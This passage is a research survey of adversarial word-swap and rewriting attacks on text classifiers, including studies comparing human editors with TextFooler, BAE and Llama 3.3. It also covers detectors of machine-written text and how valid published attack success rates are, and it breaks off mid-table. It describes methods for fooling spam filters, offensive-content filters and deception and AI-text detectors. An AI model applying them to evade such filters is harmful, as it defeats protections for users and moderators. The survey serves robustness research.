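In the toy sentiment model, an editor would probably start with "dreadful" and might first replace it with "awful". That only lowers confidence in "negative" from 95.3% to 94.8%, so the editor undoes the change and tries "dire", then also replaces "boring" with "slow", which flips the label. This takes four queries, including one for the original text. Unlike TextFooler, a person can guess which words matter and reject most bad substitutes without a query. But people get tired, and they can't know that a particular classifier gives "dire" a low weight until they try it.

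### Swapping words in film reviews

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) measured how well people can lower a classifier's confidence by editing text. They recruited 43 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each four film reviews to edit. The target classifier was RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved training. It labeled 93.8% of ordinary test reviews correctly. Participants could replace single words but not add or delete any. After each round, they saw the new label and confidence, with colors marking the words that most affected the prediction. They could undo changes and had to complete at least 15 rounds before moving to the next review.

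An editor learns little from the displayed confidence at first, because it changes very little when the model is almost certain. RoBERTa, for example, gave a review beginning "this was a dreadful, boring movie" a 99.76% probability of being negative. The change in log-odds from "dire" in the toy model lowered the toy review's confidence by 24 points, but a change of the same size would lower this review's by only 1.7 points.

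Before the main task, the crowdworkers practised on easier ones. When they wrote an ordinary film review, RoBERTa's label matched the intended sentiment 90% of the time. When they tried to write one that RoBERTa would misclassify, they succeeded 80% of the time. They also flipped the label in 86% of cases by swapping words in an existing review, without having to preserve its meaning or grammar. In the main task they had to preserve both, and their success rate fell to 48.8% of 170 reviews. They had had more practice by then, so inexperience can't explain the drop. A few academic language-processing researchers also tried the main task and did worse than the crowdworkers.

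Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues ran four algorithms on the same 170 reviews, then asked other people to rate the sentiment of every edited text from 1 to 5. They counted the sentiment as preserved if the average rating fell on the same side of 3 as the original label, and they left out texts that averaged exactly 3. The "both" column in the table below is the product of the two percentages before it, so it is only an estimate.

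| Editor | Label flipped | Sentiment preserved, if flipped | Both | Queries per valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 10.9 |
| Genetic algorithm | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| Particle swarm with HowNet | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |

People flipped the classifier's label more often than BAE and the genetic algorithm did, but they rank last when the edits must also preserve the sentiment. Their successful edits shifted readers' sentiment ratings by an average of 1.15 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.28 to 0.47 for the algorithms. The set-up may have encouraged this, because participants saw how the classifier reacted after every change but weren't told whether other readers would still call the review negative. Still, one participant did the task well, replacing "boggles"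 with "amazes" and "dullest" with "simplest" in a complaint about famous actors appearing in a very dull film. RoBERTa then labeled the review positive, but readers still gave it a sentiment rating of 1.4 and found it almost as natural as the original.

People and the algorithms showed no statistically significant difference in how natural they kept the language. Among edited reviews that flipped the classifier's prediction but kept their sentiment, naturalness ratings fell by 0.50 points for people and 0.67 for TextFooler, and rose by 0.16 for the genetic algorithm. People produced fewer than 50 such reviews, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. A grammar checker found more errors after editing in 34.7% of the reviews that people edited, compared with 56.5% for TextFooler and 92.4% for BAE. The particle swarm had the lowest share, at 22.4%.

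The study's figure of 10.9 queries for people leaves out the queries used to produce the coloured highlighting. To compute a word's saliency, the program replaced that word with an unknown token and recorded the change in confidence, which takes one query per word. These long film reviews average about 215 words, so highlighting a typical one would take about 215 queries and bring the total to about 226, not far below BAE's 293. The counts for BAE and TextFooler already include the queries those methods use to rank words. With highlighting included, people still needed far fewer queries than the genetic algorithm or the particle swarm, but their advantage over the algorithm that used the fewest queries mostly disappears.

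Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in their comparison. Nobody can ask a person to make thousands of attempts on one review, so the human query count was never going to be very large. A fairer test would limit the algorithms to as many queries as the people made. The study also shows that making few queries can still take a lot of effort. Participants averaged 111 minutes over the four reviews in the main task, or almost half an hour per review, although the times varied widely and may include breaks.

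### Which words people replace

A year later, in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) reexamined the recorded edits to see how people's differed from the algorithms'. They kept only the examples that preserved the sentiment, which left 1,303 word swaps made by people.

People and algorithms differed most clearly in how rare their substitute words were. Algorithms tend to replace a common word with a rare one, such as "annoying" with "galling", which the classifier may have learned badly, like "dire" in the toy model. TextFooler's substitutes were about 12 times rarer than the words they replaced, the genetic algorithm's about 4.5 times rarer, and people's only 1.8 times rarer. (These ratios convert the study's reported average differences in log frequency.) People therefore relied much less on the classifier's poor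 handling of rare words.

Their substitutes were also fairly close in meaning to the originals. The researchers measured the distance between each original word and its substitute in an embedding table, where 0 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. The average was 0.47 for people, 0.57 for TextFooler, 0.66 for the particle swarm and 0.69 for BAE. Only the genetic algorithm had a lower average, at 0.44. The table lacked some words, so the human figure covers 990 of the 1,303 swaps. The average distance was greater in the reviews where people flipped the label (0.52) than in those where they failed (0.44), which fits the finding that successful human edits preserved sentiment poorly.

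People inserted more emotional words than most of the algorithms did. Of the words people inserted, 20.7% were in a standard sentiment dictionary, compared with 20.8% for the particle swarm, about 14% for TextFooler and the genetic algorithm, and 4.3% for BAE. People also reversed the sentiment of some words, changing "best" to "worst", "love" to "hate" and "bad" to "great". These swaps appeared in reviews that kept their overall sentiment, because a long review can contain one reversed word and still make the writer's opinion clear. TextFooler also changed "worst" to "greatest", and the particle swarm changed "amazing" to "horrid".

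People mostly edited the beginning and end of a review. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin suggest that readers pay more attention to those parts. This brought no obvious benefit, because edits in the middle changed the classifier's confidence about as much as edits at either end. TextFooler and the particle swarm also mostly edited the beginning and end, while BAE and the genetic algorithm spread their edits evenly.

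Confidence changed most in the early rounds and much less after about the sixth. The study did not test why. People probably tried their best ideas first, and a review contains a limited number of words that strongly affect its label. The mix of reviews must also have mattered. The number of queries per success had a mean of 10.9 and a standard deviation of 13.8, which happens when many reviews flip quickly and a few take very long. Later rounds would then come largely from reviews that no edit had flipped, or from reviews that had already flipped and had little confidence left to lose. The 15-round requirement may also have kept some participants editing after they had run out of ideas. The S-shaped confidence curve can't be the cause if most reviews began near 99%, because it would make the first edits look weaker than they were.

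### Rewriting true and invented stories

People don't naturally edit by swapping single words. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) let people rewrite whole passages and compared them with a language model given the same task.

The passages came from a collection of short autobiographical stories. Some writers had described events from their own lives, and others had invented a story from a summary of someone else's. The researchers trained ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, to tell true stories from invented ones. It reached 78% accuracy and an AUC of 0.86 on 505 test stories. Editors had to make a true story look deceptive to the classifier or an invented one look truthful, while keeping the meaning, writing natural English and staying within 20 words of the original length.

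Each person worked on one story and had up to ten attempts. After each attempt, the screen showed the label and confidence for that attempt and all earlier ones. The session ended as soon as the label flipped. The researchers tried three language models and used the most effective, Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. It received the same instructions and feedback as text. After exclusions, the results covered 223 stories edited by people and 278 edited by Llama.

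| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented stories flipped to "truthful" | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| True stories flipped to "deceptive" | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Average fall in confidence, invented stories | 39.5 points | 58.8 points |
| Average fall in confidence, true stories | 34.0 points | 8.9 points |
| Classifier's accuracy after editing | 48% | 46% |
| Classifier's AUC after editing | 0.59 | 0.77 |

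People were as good at making invented stories look true as they were at making true stories look invented. Llama was far better than people at the first task but very poor at the second. These are averages, and results for individual stories could differ. ModernBERT gave one story about a breakfast with a niece an 84% probability of being deceptive. After a participant's first rewrite, in a plainer, rambling style, the classifier called it truthful with 77.7% confidence. Llama's first rewrite, which added phrases like "savoring the treat", lowered the probability of deception to 50.4%, not quite enough to change the label.

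Changes in wording help explain the asymmetry. According to one theory of lying, true accounts contain more sensory and contextual detail and fewer words about thinking, because the writer is describing a remembered experience. When people wanted a story to look true, they raised its score on a measure of such detail and used fewer thinking words, as the theory predicts. When they wanted it to look false, they did the opposite. Llama raised the detail score and cut thinking words for both goals.

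Pfründer and colleagues conclude that people have a working knowledge of how lies sound, even though they describe it badly when asked, and that the model lacks this knowledge. They suggest that training models to be helpful and honest may be responsible, but this is untested because all three models they tried had been through such training. The gap between true and invented stories also varied between models. Qwen 3 lowered confidence by an average of 17 points on true stories and 35 on invented ones, so it was more balanced than Llama but lowered confidence less overall. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and its failure on true stories may not carry over to current models.

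The researchers also consider the explanation that lies are easier to disguise than truths. A classifier that relies on signs of deception will label a text truthful once those signs are gone, and rewriting a whole passage can remove many of them. But people found it about equally hard to disguise lies as truths and truths as lies, which suggests that much of the asymmetry comes from the way Llama writes.

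The experiment used only one classifier, which may have learned little about lying in general. On four other collections of true and deceptive texts, including hotel reviews and courtroom testimony, it was 51% to 59% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing. Its "truthful" score may therefore depend largely on the style of this set of stories. People could have succeeded by finding that style through trial and error rather than by understanding deception, although their edits match the theory.

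### Why accuracy and AUC disagree

The classifier's accuracy was nearly the same on stories edited by people and stories edited by Llama, but its AUC was much lower on those edited by people. This can happen because accuracy depends on the threshold and AUC does not. A made-up example with two true and two invented stories illustrates this. The numbers are the probability of "truthful", and the threshold is 0.5.

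| | True A | True B | Invented C | Invented D | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 100% | 1 |
| All edits push towards "truthful" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 50% | 1 |
| Edits push each story towards the wrong label | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 50% | 0.75 |

In the second row, the classifier labels every story truthful and gets half of them wrong, but every true story still scores higher than every invented one, so raising the threshold to 0.8 would make all four labels correct. In the third row, true story B has fallen below invented story C, so no threshold can label all four stories correctly.

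The results of Llama's edits resemble the second row. The classifier still correctly labelled 96% of the true stories but only 9% of the invented ones. Editing stopped as soon as the label changed, so the invented stories had often only just crossed the threshold, and many still scored below the true ones. The results of people's edits resemble the third row. The classifier correctly labelled 48% of the true stories and 47% of the invented ones, and the two groups' scores largely overlapped.

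Accuracy also depends on the mix of texts. Llama's edits worked better on invented stories, which counted for more because it edited 160 of them and 118 true ones. With equal numbers of each, accuracy would have been about 53% after Llama's edits and 48% after people's.

The starting AUC of 0.86 is for all 505 test stories, including many that the classifier got wrong or was unsure about. The editors worked only on stories that it had labeled correctly with at least 80% confidence. In that group, every true story had a "truthful" probability of 0.8 or more and every invented one had 0.2 or less, so the AUC was 1 before editing. The fall from 0.86 to 0.59 therefore understates the effect of the edits on those stories.

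Pfründer and colleagues predicted that both kinds of editing would lower the AUC to 0.5, the level of guessing, but neither did. The AUC can fall as low as 0, which would happen if editors flipped every label, because all the invented stories would then score above all the true ones. Ending each session at the first flip also kept the AUC higher, since an editor who continued could have pushed the story further past the threshold.

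### How much of the effect comes from rewriting alone

Using only stories with confident predictions made them comparable, because the classifier's confidence in each could drop substantially. It also created a risk of regression to the mean. Texts with extreme scores often have them partly by luck, so almost any change will bring the score back towards the average. Some of the drop might have occurred without any attempt to mislead the classifier.

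To check this, the researchers asked Llama to paraphrase the stories without mentioning truth, lies or a classifier. Confidence in the label of the invented stories fell by an average of 32.0 points, and 35.4% of them flipped to "truthful". On its first attempt in the main experiment, when it was told the goal, Llama lowered confidence by 44.7 points and flipped 53.8%. Being told the goal added about 13 points to the fall in confidence and 18 points to the share of stories flipped, so most of the first-attempt effect came from paraphrasing alone.

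Regression to the mean can't account for all of the 32 points, because it should also have affected the true stories. Plain paraphrasing lowered confidence in the true stories by only 1 point and changed the classification of 0.8% of them. A more likely cause is that ModernBERT associates Llama's usual style with truthful stories. That style was distinctive enough that a simple classifier trained on 30 measures of wording could tell Llama's versions from the originals with 99% to 100% accuracy, compared with 70% to 77% for people's versions.

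The study didn't include paraphrases written without a goal, so it can't show how much of people's 52.7% success rate on invented stories came from rewriting alone. People succeeded equally often in both directions, which suggests that they did respond to the goal, since the same stylistic habit would probably have helped in one direction and hurt in the other.

The study also controlled for changes in meaning. Another 349 people read a three-sentence summary of the original event and rated, from 1 to 5, how realistically each version followed from it. The originals averaged 3.56, Llama's versions 3.66 and people's versions 3.15. The researchers then removed the lowest-rated human versions one at a time until they no longer found strong evidence of a difference from the originals, which eliminated 70 of 293 (24%). They removed none of Llama's versions for this reason, but they had already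 excluded 52 of its 330 sessions because the texts were too short.

Removing texts from only one side makes the comparison harder to interpret. People flipped the label on 117 of the 223 remaining stories. Over all 293, their success rate would be 40% if none of the removed versions had flipped the label and 64% if all of them had. Both extremes are unlikely, but the exclusions could change the result substantially. This doesn't affect the main finding about true stories, where Llama flipped only 5 of 118.

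In both experiments, people's edits departed further from the original text than the algorithms' edits did. The tables in the 2021 study show that 58% of successful human edits preserved the sentiment, compared with 82% to 93% for the algorithms, and they show no clear difference in naturalness. Pfründer and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that the human edits in that study "remained valid more often" than the automated ones.

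Changes in meaning also matter differently in each experiment. A film review's true label depends on its words, so a careless swap can make a negative review positive. A story's true label depends on whether the event happened to the writer, so rewording can't change it, even if the new version sounds true or drifts from the original facts.

### Are people efficient editors?

People appeared far more efficient than algorithms in 2021 and less so in 2026, but the experiments differed in almost everything that affects this comparison.

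| | Film reviews, 2021 | Life stories, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed edits | Replacing single words | Rewriting the whole text |
| Rounds | At least 15 | At most 10 |
| Rival | Four search algorithms | Llama 3.3 |
| Measure of efficiency | Queries per valid success | Attempts until the largest fall in confidence |
| People | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| Rival's result | 293 to 140,956 | 3.0 |

The most important difference is probably that people were compared with a search algorithm in 2021 and with a language model by 2026. A search algorithm has little information about which substitute will work, so it tests hundreds on the classifier. People needed far fewer queries in 2021 because they used their knowledge of English to choose a few plausible versions. A language model can do the same with what it has learned about language.

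The 2026 measure also overstates Llama's efficiency, because it counts an editor as efficient for reaching its largest fall early, even if that fall is small. On true stories, Llama needed an average of 3.9 attempts to reach its largest fall, which was only 8.9 points, while people needed 4.7 attempts to reach a fall of 34.0 points. That difference in attempts was not statistically significant. There was a clear difference on invented stories, where people needed 4.2 attempts and Llama needed 2.4.

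Pfründer and colleagues also counted the attempts before the first flip, using only the sessions that succeeded. People needed 3.3 attempts on average, and Llama needed 2.0. But 145 of Llama's 150 successes were invented stories, which took fewer attempts to flip than true ones. The gap was not significant once the analysis accounted for whether a story was true or invented and for other differences between stories. So the evidence that people need more attempts is fairly weak, and it comes mainly from invented stories, which Llama was especially good at flipping.

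### Human editing and detectors of machine-written text

In both experiments, people could see the classifier's confidence while they edited. Measurements on detectors of machine-written text show that ordinary editing can also change a classifier's score.

In *MixDetect*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a detector that estimates how much of a text AI has written or edited, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested two versions, the second of which was also trained on fully machine-written texts. When experts revised machine-written answers, the average score fell by 0.070 with the first version and 0.168 with the second, and the score dropped in 66.5% and 70.4% of cases, respectively. In another collection, edited by professional writers, the average fell by 0.192 and 0.116, and the score dropped in 96.8% and 78.0% of cases. Further editing by AI raised the score. When people revised human-written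 essays, the average score stayed almost exactly the same, at 0.011.

The expert revisions came from *Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), a collection in which such texts often escaped detection in tests of 33 detector configurations. The experts set out to correct facts and improve the style, and they changed about 70% of the text on average. A lower score after that much human editing is not clearly a mistake. Unlike an adversarial edit, this kind of revision can change the correct label, because it makes the text partly human.

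The right label stays the same when a professional editor corrects a person's own writing. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers of English, before and after human editors corrected them. The corrections lowered the average AI score of one detector, MAGE, by 0.108, and the share of manuscripts it wrongly labeled as machine-written fell by 10.7 percentage points. Another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, gave the corrected manuscripts an average score 0.032 higher, and its share of wrong labels rose by 4.6 percentage points. The change in score was large enough to matter in practice for seven of the 13 detectors, by the usual standards for effect size.

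## Whether the edited text still means the same

In the film-review experiment, other readers found that only 58% of people's successful edits had kept the sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler. This problem rarely arises with images, because a program can change every pixel slightly without visibly changing the picture. Researchers can therefore define an acceptable edit by the largest change allowed to any pixel. With text, anyone who compares the two versions can see every edit, and a single word can change the true label, as "superb" did in the toy review. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, point out that attacking a sentiment classifier would be trivial if edits that change the true label counted as successes.

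### Four requirements

An edited text may have to keep its label, keep its meaning, follow the rules of grammar and avoid arousing suspicion. An edit can meet some of these requirements and fail others. If an editor replaces "dog" with "cat" in the toy review, the meaning changes but the review is still negative. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes the opposite case, in which a classifier separates modern from early modern English and replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. "The plot are dreadful" is ungrammatical, but readers understand it. TextFooler turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical but looks as if a computer has altered it.

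The purpose of the text determines which requirements matter.

| Purpose of the edited text | Same label | Same meaning | Correct grammar | No suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training examples for a classifier | yes | no | no | no |
| Fake review | yes | overall opinion only | mostly | yes |
| Plagiarised essay | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Disguised insult | yes | roughly | no | no |
| Pirated document | yes | yes | no | no |

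Morris and colleagues give the examples of the essay and the pirated document. People who download a pirated document may know that someone has altered it and not care. The reader of a disguised insult may also tolerate odd spelling, but a shopper who notices odd wording in a review may stop believing it.

### Automatic checks and where they fail

A search algorithm may try thousands of edits, far too many for people to judge, so most attacks use automatic checks. To check meaning, a program called a sentence encoder turns each text into a vector. The similarity of two texts with vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

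similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

and the attack rejects any edit that takes it below a set minimum.

Antonyms can pass a similarity check. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example from a task in which a classifier predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence says that two bearded men are sitting side by side, and the classifier correctly predicts that "Two men are sitting down" follows from it. An algorithm then changes the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", which the classifier correctly labels a contradiction. But the Universal Sentence Encoder, often used for these checks, gives the two versions a similarity of 0.93, so a standard attack would accept the edit and wrongly record a success.

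Antonyms often appear in similar contexts, so encoders that learn from context may give them similar vectors. The unchanged words also keep the similarity high. Suppose an encoder averaged its word vectors, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Replacing k of n words would then give a similarity of (n − k) / n. One swap would give 0.95 in a 20-word review and 0.995 in a 215-word review, whatever the new word meant. Real encoders capture more meaning, but Morris notes that one swap also lowers their similarity scores less as a text gets longer. TextFooler therefore compares only a window of 15 words around each swap.

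Morris also tested the encoder on 1,000 sentences, replacing 10% to 50% of the words with either synonyms or antonyms. The encoder's similarity scores separated the synonym versions from the antonym versions with an AUC of only 0.635, where guessing would give 0.5. BERTScore, which compares texts word by word, reached 0.710. The test was hard partly because it mixed light and heavy edits, and a sentence with half its words replaced by synonyms may well score lower than one with a single antonym.

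Grammar checkers can detect ungrammatical edits, but they don't flag an antonym that fits the sentence grammatically. LanguageTool, which applies thousands of hand-written rules, found more errors after editing than before in 50% of the texts edited by TextFooler and 32% of those edited by the genetic algorithm, according to Morris and colleagues. Some were errors that people hardly ever make, such as "to knew". However, LanguageTool misses many errors that readers notice. In Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, it found errors in 17.7% of edited texts, while people who saw the originals alongside reported new errors in 40.6%.

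A fluency check, usually based on perplexity, catches clumsy wording, but an antonym can be as fluent as the word it replaces. Morris's antonym swaps had all passed such a filter. Fluency checks can also fail on nonsense. Xu and colleagues found that a BERT model trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable English rated jumbled strings of words as very acceptable. A score based on sentence probability agreed much better with human ratings.

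### Success rates under stricter limits

Morris and colleagues showed people original and edited texts side by side and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70, both below the required 4. Alzantot and colleagues, who created the genetic algorithm, had reported that people found its texts similar to the originals. The wording of the question may explain the difference, because people tend to call passages "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meaning has changed.

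Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter limits for TextFooler, without changing its search algorithm. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 between a word and its replacement and to 0.98 between the original and edited texts, measured with a BERT-based encoder. They also rejected edits that introduced grammar errors.

| Texts | Success rate before | Success rate after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
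|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

The attack's success rate fell from about 95% to 7.2% on one set of sentence pairs and 14.8% on another. The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Without it, the attack succeeded on 52.9% of the short film reviews, compared with 28.7% without the sentence check and 11.6% without the grammar check.

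The stricter limits also reject good edits, so the results don't show that about 88% of the original successes on short reviews were invalid. In one review, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which switched the label from negative to positive. Many readers would accept that edit, but the stricter attack found no usable edit in that review. Other edits deserved rejection, such as "terribly jointed portrayals" for "beautifully articulated portrayals". The limits were also designed to preserve a review's meaning, and an edit can change that meaning without changing the sentiment.

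### How readers label the edited texts

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether people still gave edited texts their original labels. They ran nine word-swapping attacks on DistilBERT classifiers of film and business reviews, using texts of up to 50 words. Each of 378 participants read five edited and five unaltered texts in random order and marked each as positive or negative, without seeing the original of any edited text. Participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the edited texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. In another part of the survey, participants saw both versions and rated how well the edit had kept the meaning.

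| Attack | Original label given | Suspected of computer alteration | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| Improved genetic algorithm | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov's greedy search | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster genetic algorithm | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
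| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |

BAE and CLARE, which both use a masked language model to choose words, produced some of the least suspicious texts, but readers gave those texts their original label only slightly more often than chance.

The figure of 71.86% does not mean that 28% of the edits changed the true label, because readers also disagreed with the labels of 11% of the unaltered texts. A rough correction is possible. Let q be the share of edited texts that kept their sentiment, and assume that readers label those as accurately as unaltered texts. If all the others now express the opposite sentiment just as clearly, then

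71.86 = 88.78q + 11.22(1 − q),

which makes q about 0.78, so 22% of the edited texts changed sentiment. If the others instead became so unclear that readers had to guess, 50 replaces 11.22 and the share of spoiled texts rises to 44%. The same calculation gives 4% to 7% for TextFooler and 43% to 86% for BAE and CLARE. These estimates may be too high, since attacks probably succeed more often on reviews that were ambiguous to begin with.

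The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the original label, though readers found texts with more changes less clear and more suspicious. This fits the idea that a single badly chosen word can reverse the sentiment. Limiting the number of edits therefore does little to preserve the original label.

Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, found a similar loss with a different task. They gave machine-learning graduate students 250 yes-or-no questions about passages. A third of these examples were unaltered, and the rest were TextFooler edits that had fooled a classifier trained with both MVP, the researchers' training method, and adversarial training. The students' accuracy was 85% on unaltered examples and 74% on edited ones, and their average confidence in their answers fell from 90% to 75%.

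The same correction suggests that 16% to 31% of these edits had changed or obscured the right answer. The classifier's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 54.0% under the attack, a loss of 27.7 points. If 16% to 31% of that loss came from invalid edits, a fairer figure for accuracy after the attack would be about 58% to 63%. The classifier was more robust than its published score suggested, but it still had a serious weakness.

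### Whether edited texts look suspicious

Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the edited texts and 21.43% of the unaltered ones. Morris and colleagues had found similar rates with TextFooler's edits to short film reviews, where people judged 57% of the edited texts and 19% of the originals to be computer-altered. The students in Raman and colleagues' study were less suspicious, flagging 29% of the edited examples and 6% of the unaltered ones.

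All three studies asked for a yes-or-no answer. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) instead used a scale from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Readers rated original film reviews and versions edited by TextFooler, BAE, a genetic algorithm and a program that introduces misspellings. The edited reviews averaged 2.42 and the originals 2.05. Readers gave a score of 4 or 5 to 27% of the edited reviews and 17% of the originals. If any score above 1 counts as suspicion, the figures rise to 71% and 61%, but the gap is still only 10 percentage points, compared with 39 in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study.

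It is unclear from the studies why the gaps differ so much. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked about grammar and clarity before asking whether a computer had altered the text, which may have drawn attention to odd wording. Tonni and colleagues tested another possible explanation, that their readers expected about half the reviews to be genuine when most were edited. They told a new group that most of the reviews were edited. This group was more suspicious of both edited and original reviews, and the gap between them shrank from 0.37 to 0.22 points.

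The studies also differ on which attacks look most suspicious. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants suspected TextFooler's texts more often than BAE's, while Tonni and colleagues' readers rated BAE's texts more suspicious on average (2.68) than TextFooler's (2.24). The researchers could not explain this reversal, which makes any single ranking of attacks by suspiciousness unreliable.

Clarity seems to be a better guide to suspicion than similarity to the original. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants suspected 86.8% of the texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". In Tonni and colleagues' data, none of 11 automatic similarity measures correlated with suspicion more strongly than 0.14 in either direction. A text can stay close to the original and still contain an obviously odd word. Tonni and colleagues also trained a model to predict suspicion,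 which reached a moderate correlation of 0.515.

It is less certain whether grammar errors make readers suspicious. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that they don't, because participants seemed to report more errors in texts they believed were written by people. But the questionnaire asked whether each text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, participants actually reported more errors in the texts they found suspicious. That mistake would also explain why BERT-Attack had the fewest reported errors when people read its texts alone, but the most when they compared them with the originals.

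### What remains of the published success rates

The claim that most reported attacks are invalid is too broad if an edit only has to keep the text's correct label. TextFooler changed the classifier's label for 87% of the short film reviews that BERT got right. If 4% to 7% of those edits spoiled the sentiment, its success rate falls to about 81% to 84%. BAE's word replacements succeeded on about 48% of such reviews, but only 7% to 28% would remain if 43% to 86% of the edits spoiled the sentiment. These figures are rough because they combine experiments with different classifiers and texts, but they show that no single correction works for all attacks. Xu and colleagues concluded that all the attacks they tested with human judges lost some of the original sentiment in order to fool the classifier, in effect succeeding by changing the correct answer. With TextFooler and HotFlip, however, readers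 agreed with the original sentiment more often when the attack was stronger.

The claim is much stronger if the edit must also preserve meaning and grammar. Under Morris and colleagues' limits, the success rate was between 5% and 15%. On short film reviews, a more thorough search with the genetic algorithm raised it only from 10.6% to 12.0% and used over 160 times as many queries. Synonym swaps that people accept as faithful therefore seem to fool BERT fairly rarely.

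The attacks that remain successful still expose serious errors. In one, changing "film" to "films" in a review that advised readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack switched BERT's label from negative to positive. Other kinds of edits may also succeed more often than synonym swaps. The rewriting method R&R caused BERT to misclassify 63.4% of short film reviews with a minimum similarity of 0.95, but an automatic check set that limit, and some of these successes may be invalid too.

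Whether readers suspect that a text was edited matters only for some uses. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that realistic attacks need not be imperceptible, because someone who wants an offensive message to pass a filter only needs it to stay offensive. Dyrmishi and colleagues also say that the right criteria depend on the use, and that they don't mean to label any attack "worse than claimed". They found that readers suspected 60% of the edited texts. This is a serious objection to an attack that depends on fake reviews looking genuine, but not to one whose readers don't care whether the text was edited. A changed label is a problem for both, since a message that is no longer offensive doesn't achieve the attacker's aim even if it passes the filter.

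Developers who test their own classifiers have another reason to keep clumsy examples whose label is still clear, because people also write clumsily. Readers suspected that a computer had altered about a fifth of the unaltered reviews. A classifier that handles only polished text will mislabel some of those reviews even when no one is trying to fool it.

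## What an editor gains from knowing how the model works

The editors described so far knew different amounts about their targets. TextFooler uses only the classifier's confidence, the participants in the film-review study also saw coloured words, and HotFlip needs the gradients. An editor who knows more can make fewer guesses and trial edits. This advantage is smaller when the editor could have learned the same thing from a few queries to the classifier.

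The table lists five levels of knowledge for the toy review, in which "dreadful" has a weight of -2.5, "boring" -1.5 and "funny" +1.0.

| What the editor knows | What this allows | In the toy review |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Choosing swaps from general knowledge of such texts | The editor may pick "awful" and never learn that it barely helps |
| The label | Seeing whether an edit has worked | "dire" on its own still gives "negative" |
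| The confidence | Comparing edits that have not yet worked | "awful" gives 0.948 and "dire" gives 0.711 |
| Word saliency or a list of features | Choosing where to edit before trying anything | "dreadful" matters most, but its weakest synonym remains unknown |
| All the parameters | Calculating the effect of each swap without a query | "dire" adds 2.1 to the score and "slow" adds 1.2 |

Much research on editing assumes that the editor can see the model's confidence. *A Visual Analytics Framework for Adversarial Text Generation* (Laughlin, Collins and colleagues, 2019), for example, describes a tool in which a genetic algorithm swaps words and a person repairs the clumsy swaps while watching the confidence score. The tool works with any classifier that returns a score with its label.

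### Editing without any feedback

An editor who never sees the classifier's output may still know what its training texts looked like. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek padded spam messages with words typical of legitimate email. Without feedback from the filters, they got half of the blocked messages past each of two types of filter.

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, tried something similar on neural networks. They trained their own models, combined six of them, and recorded how far each possible synonym swap in the training texts moved the combined score away from the right label. The swaps with the largest average effect made up a fixed list that an editor can apply to any new text without querying the target model. They also made a simpler list from word counts alone,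 by checking which words appear unusually often with one label. In the film reviews they used, "flaws" goes with positive reviews and "flaw" mostly with negative ones.

The table compares the success rates of both lists with those of PWWS, the query-based method that weights saliency by the best available substitute.

| Target and texts | List from word counts | List from six models | PWWS | Queries used by PWWS |
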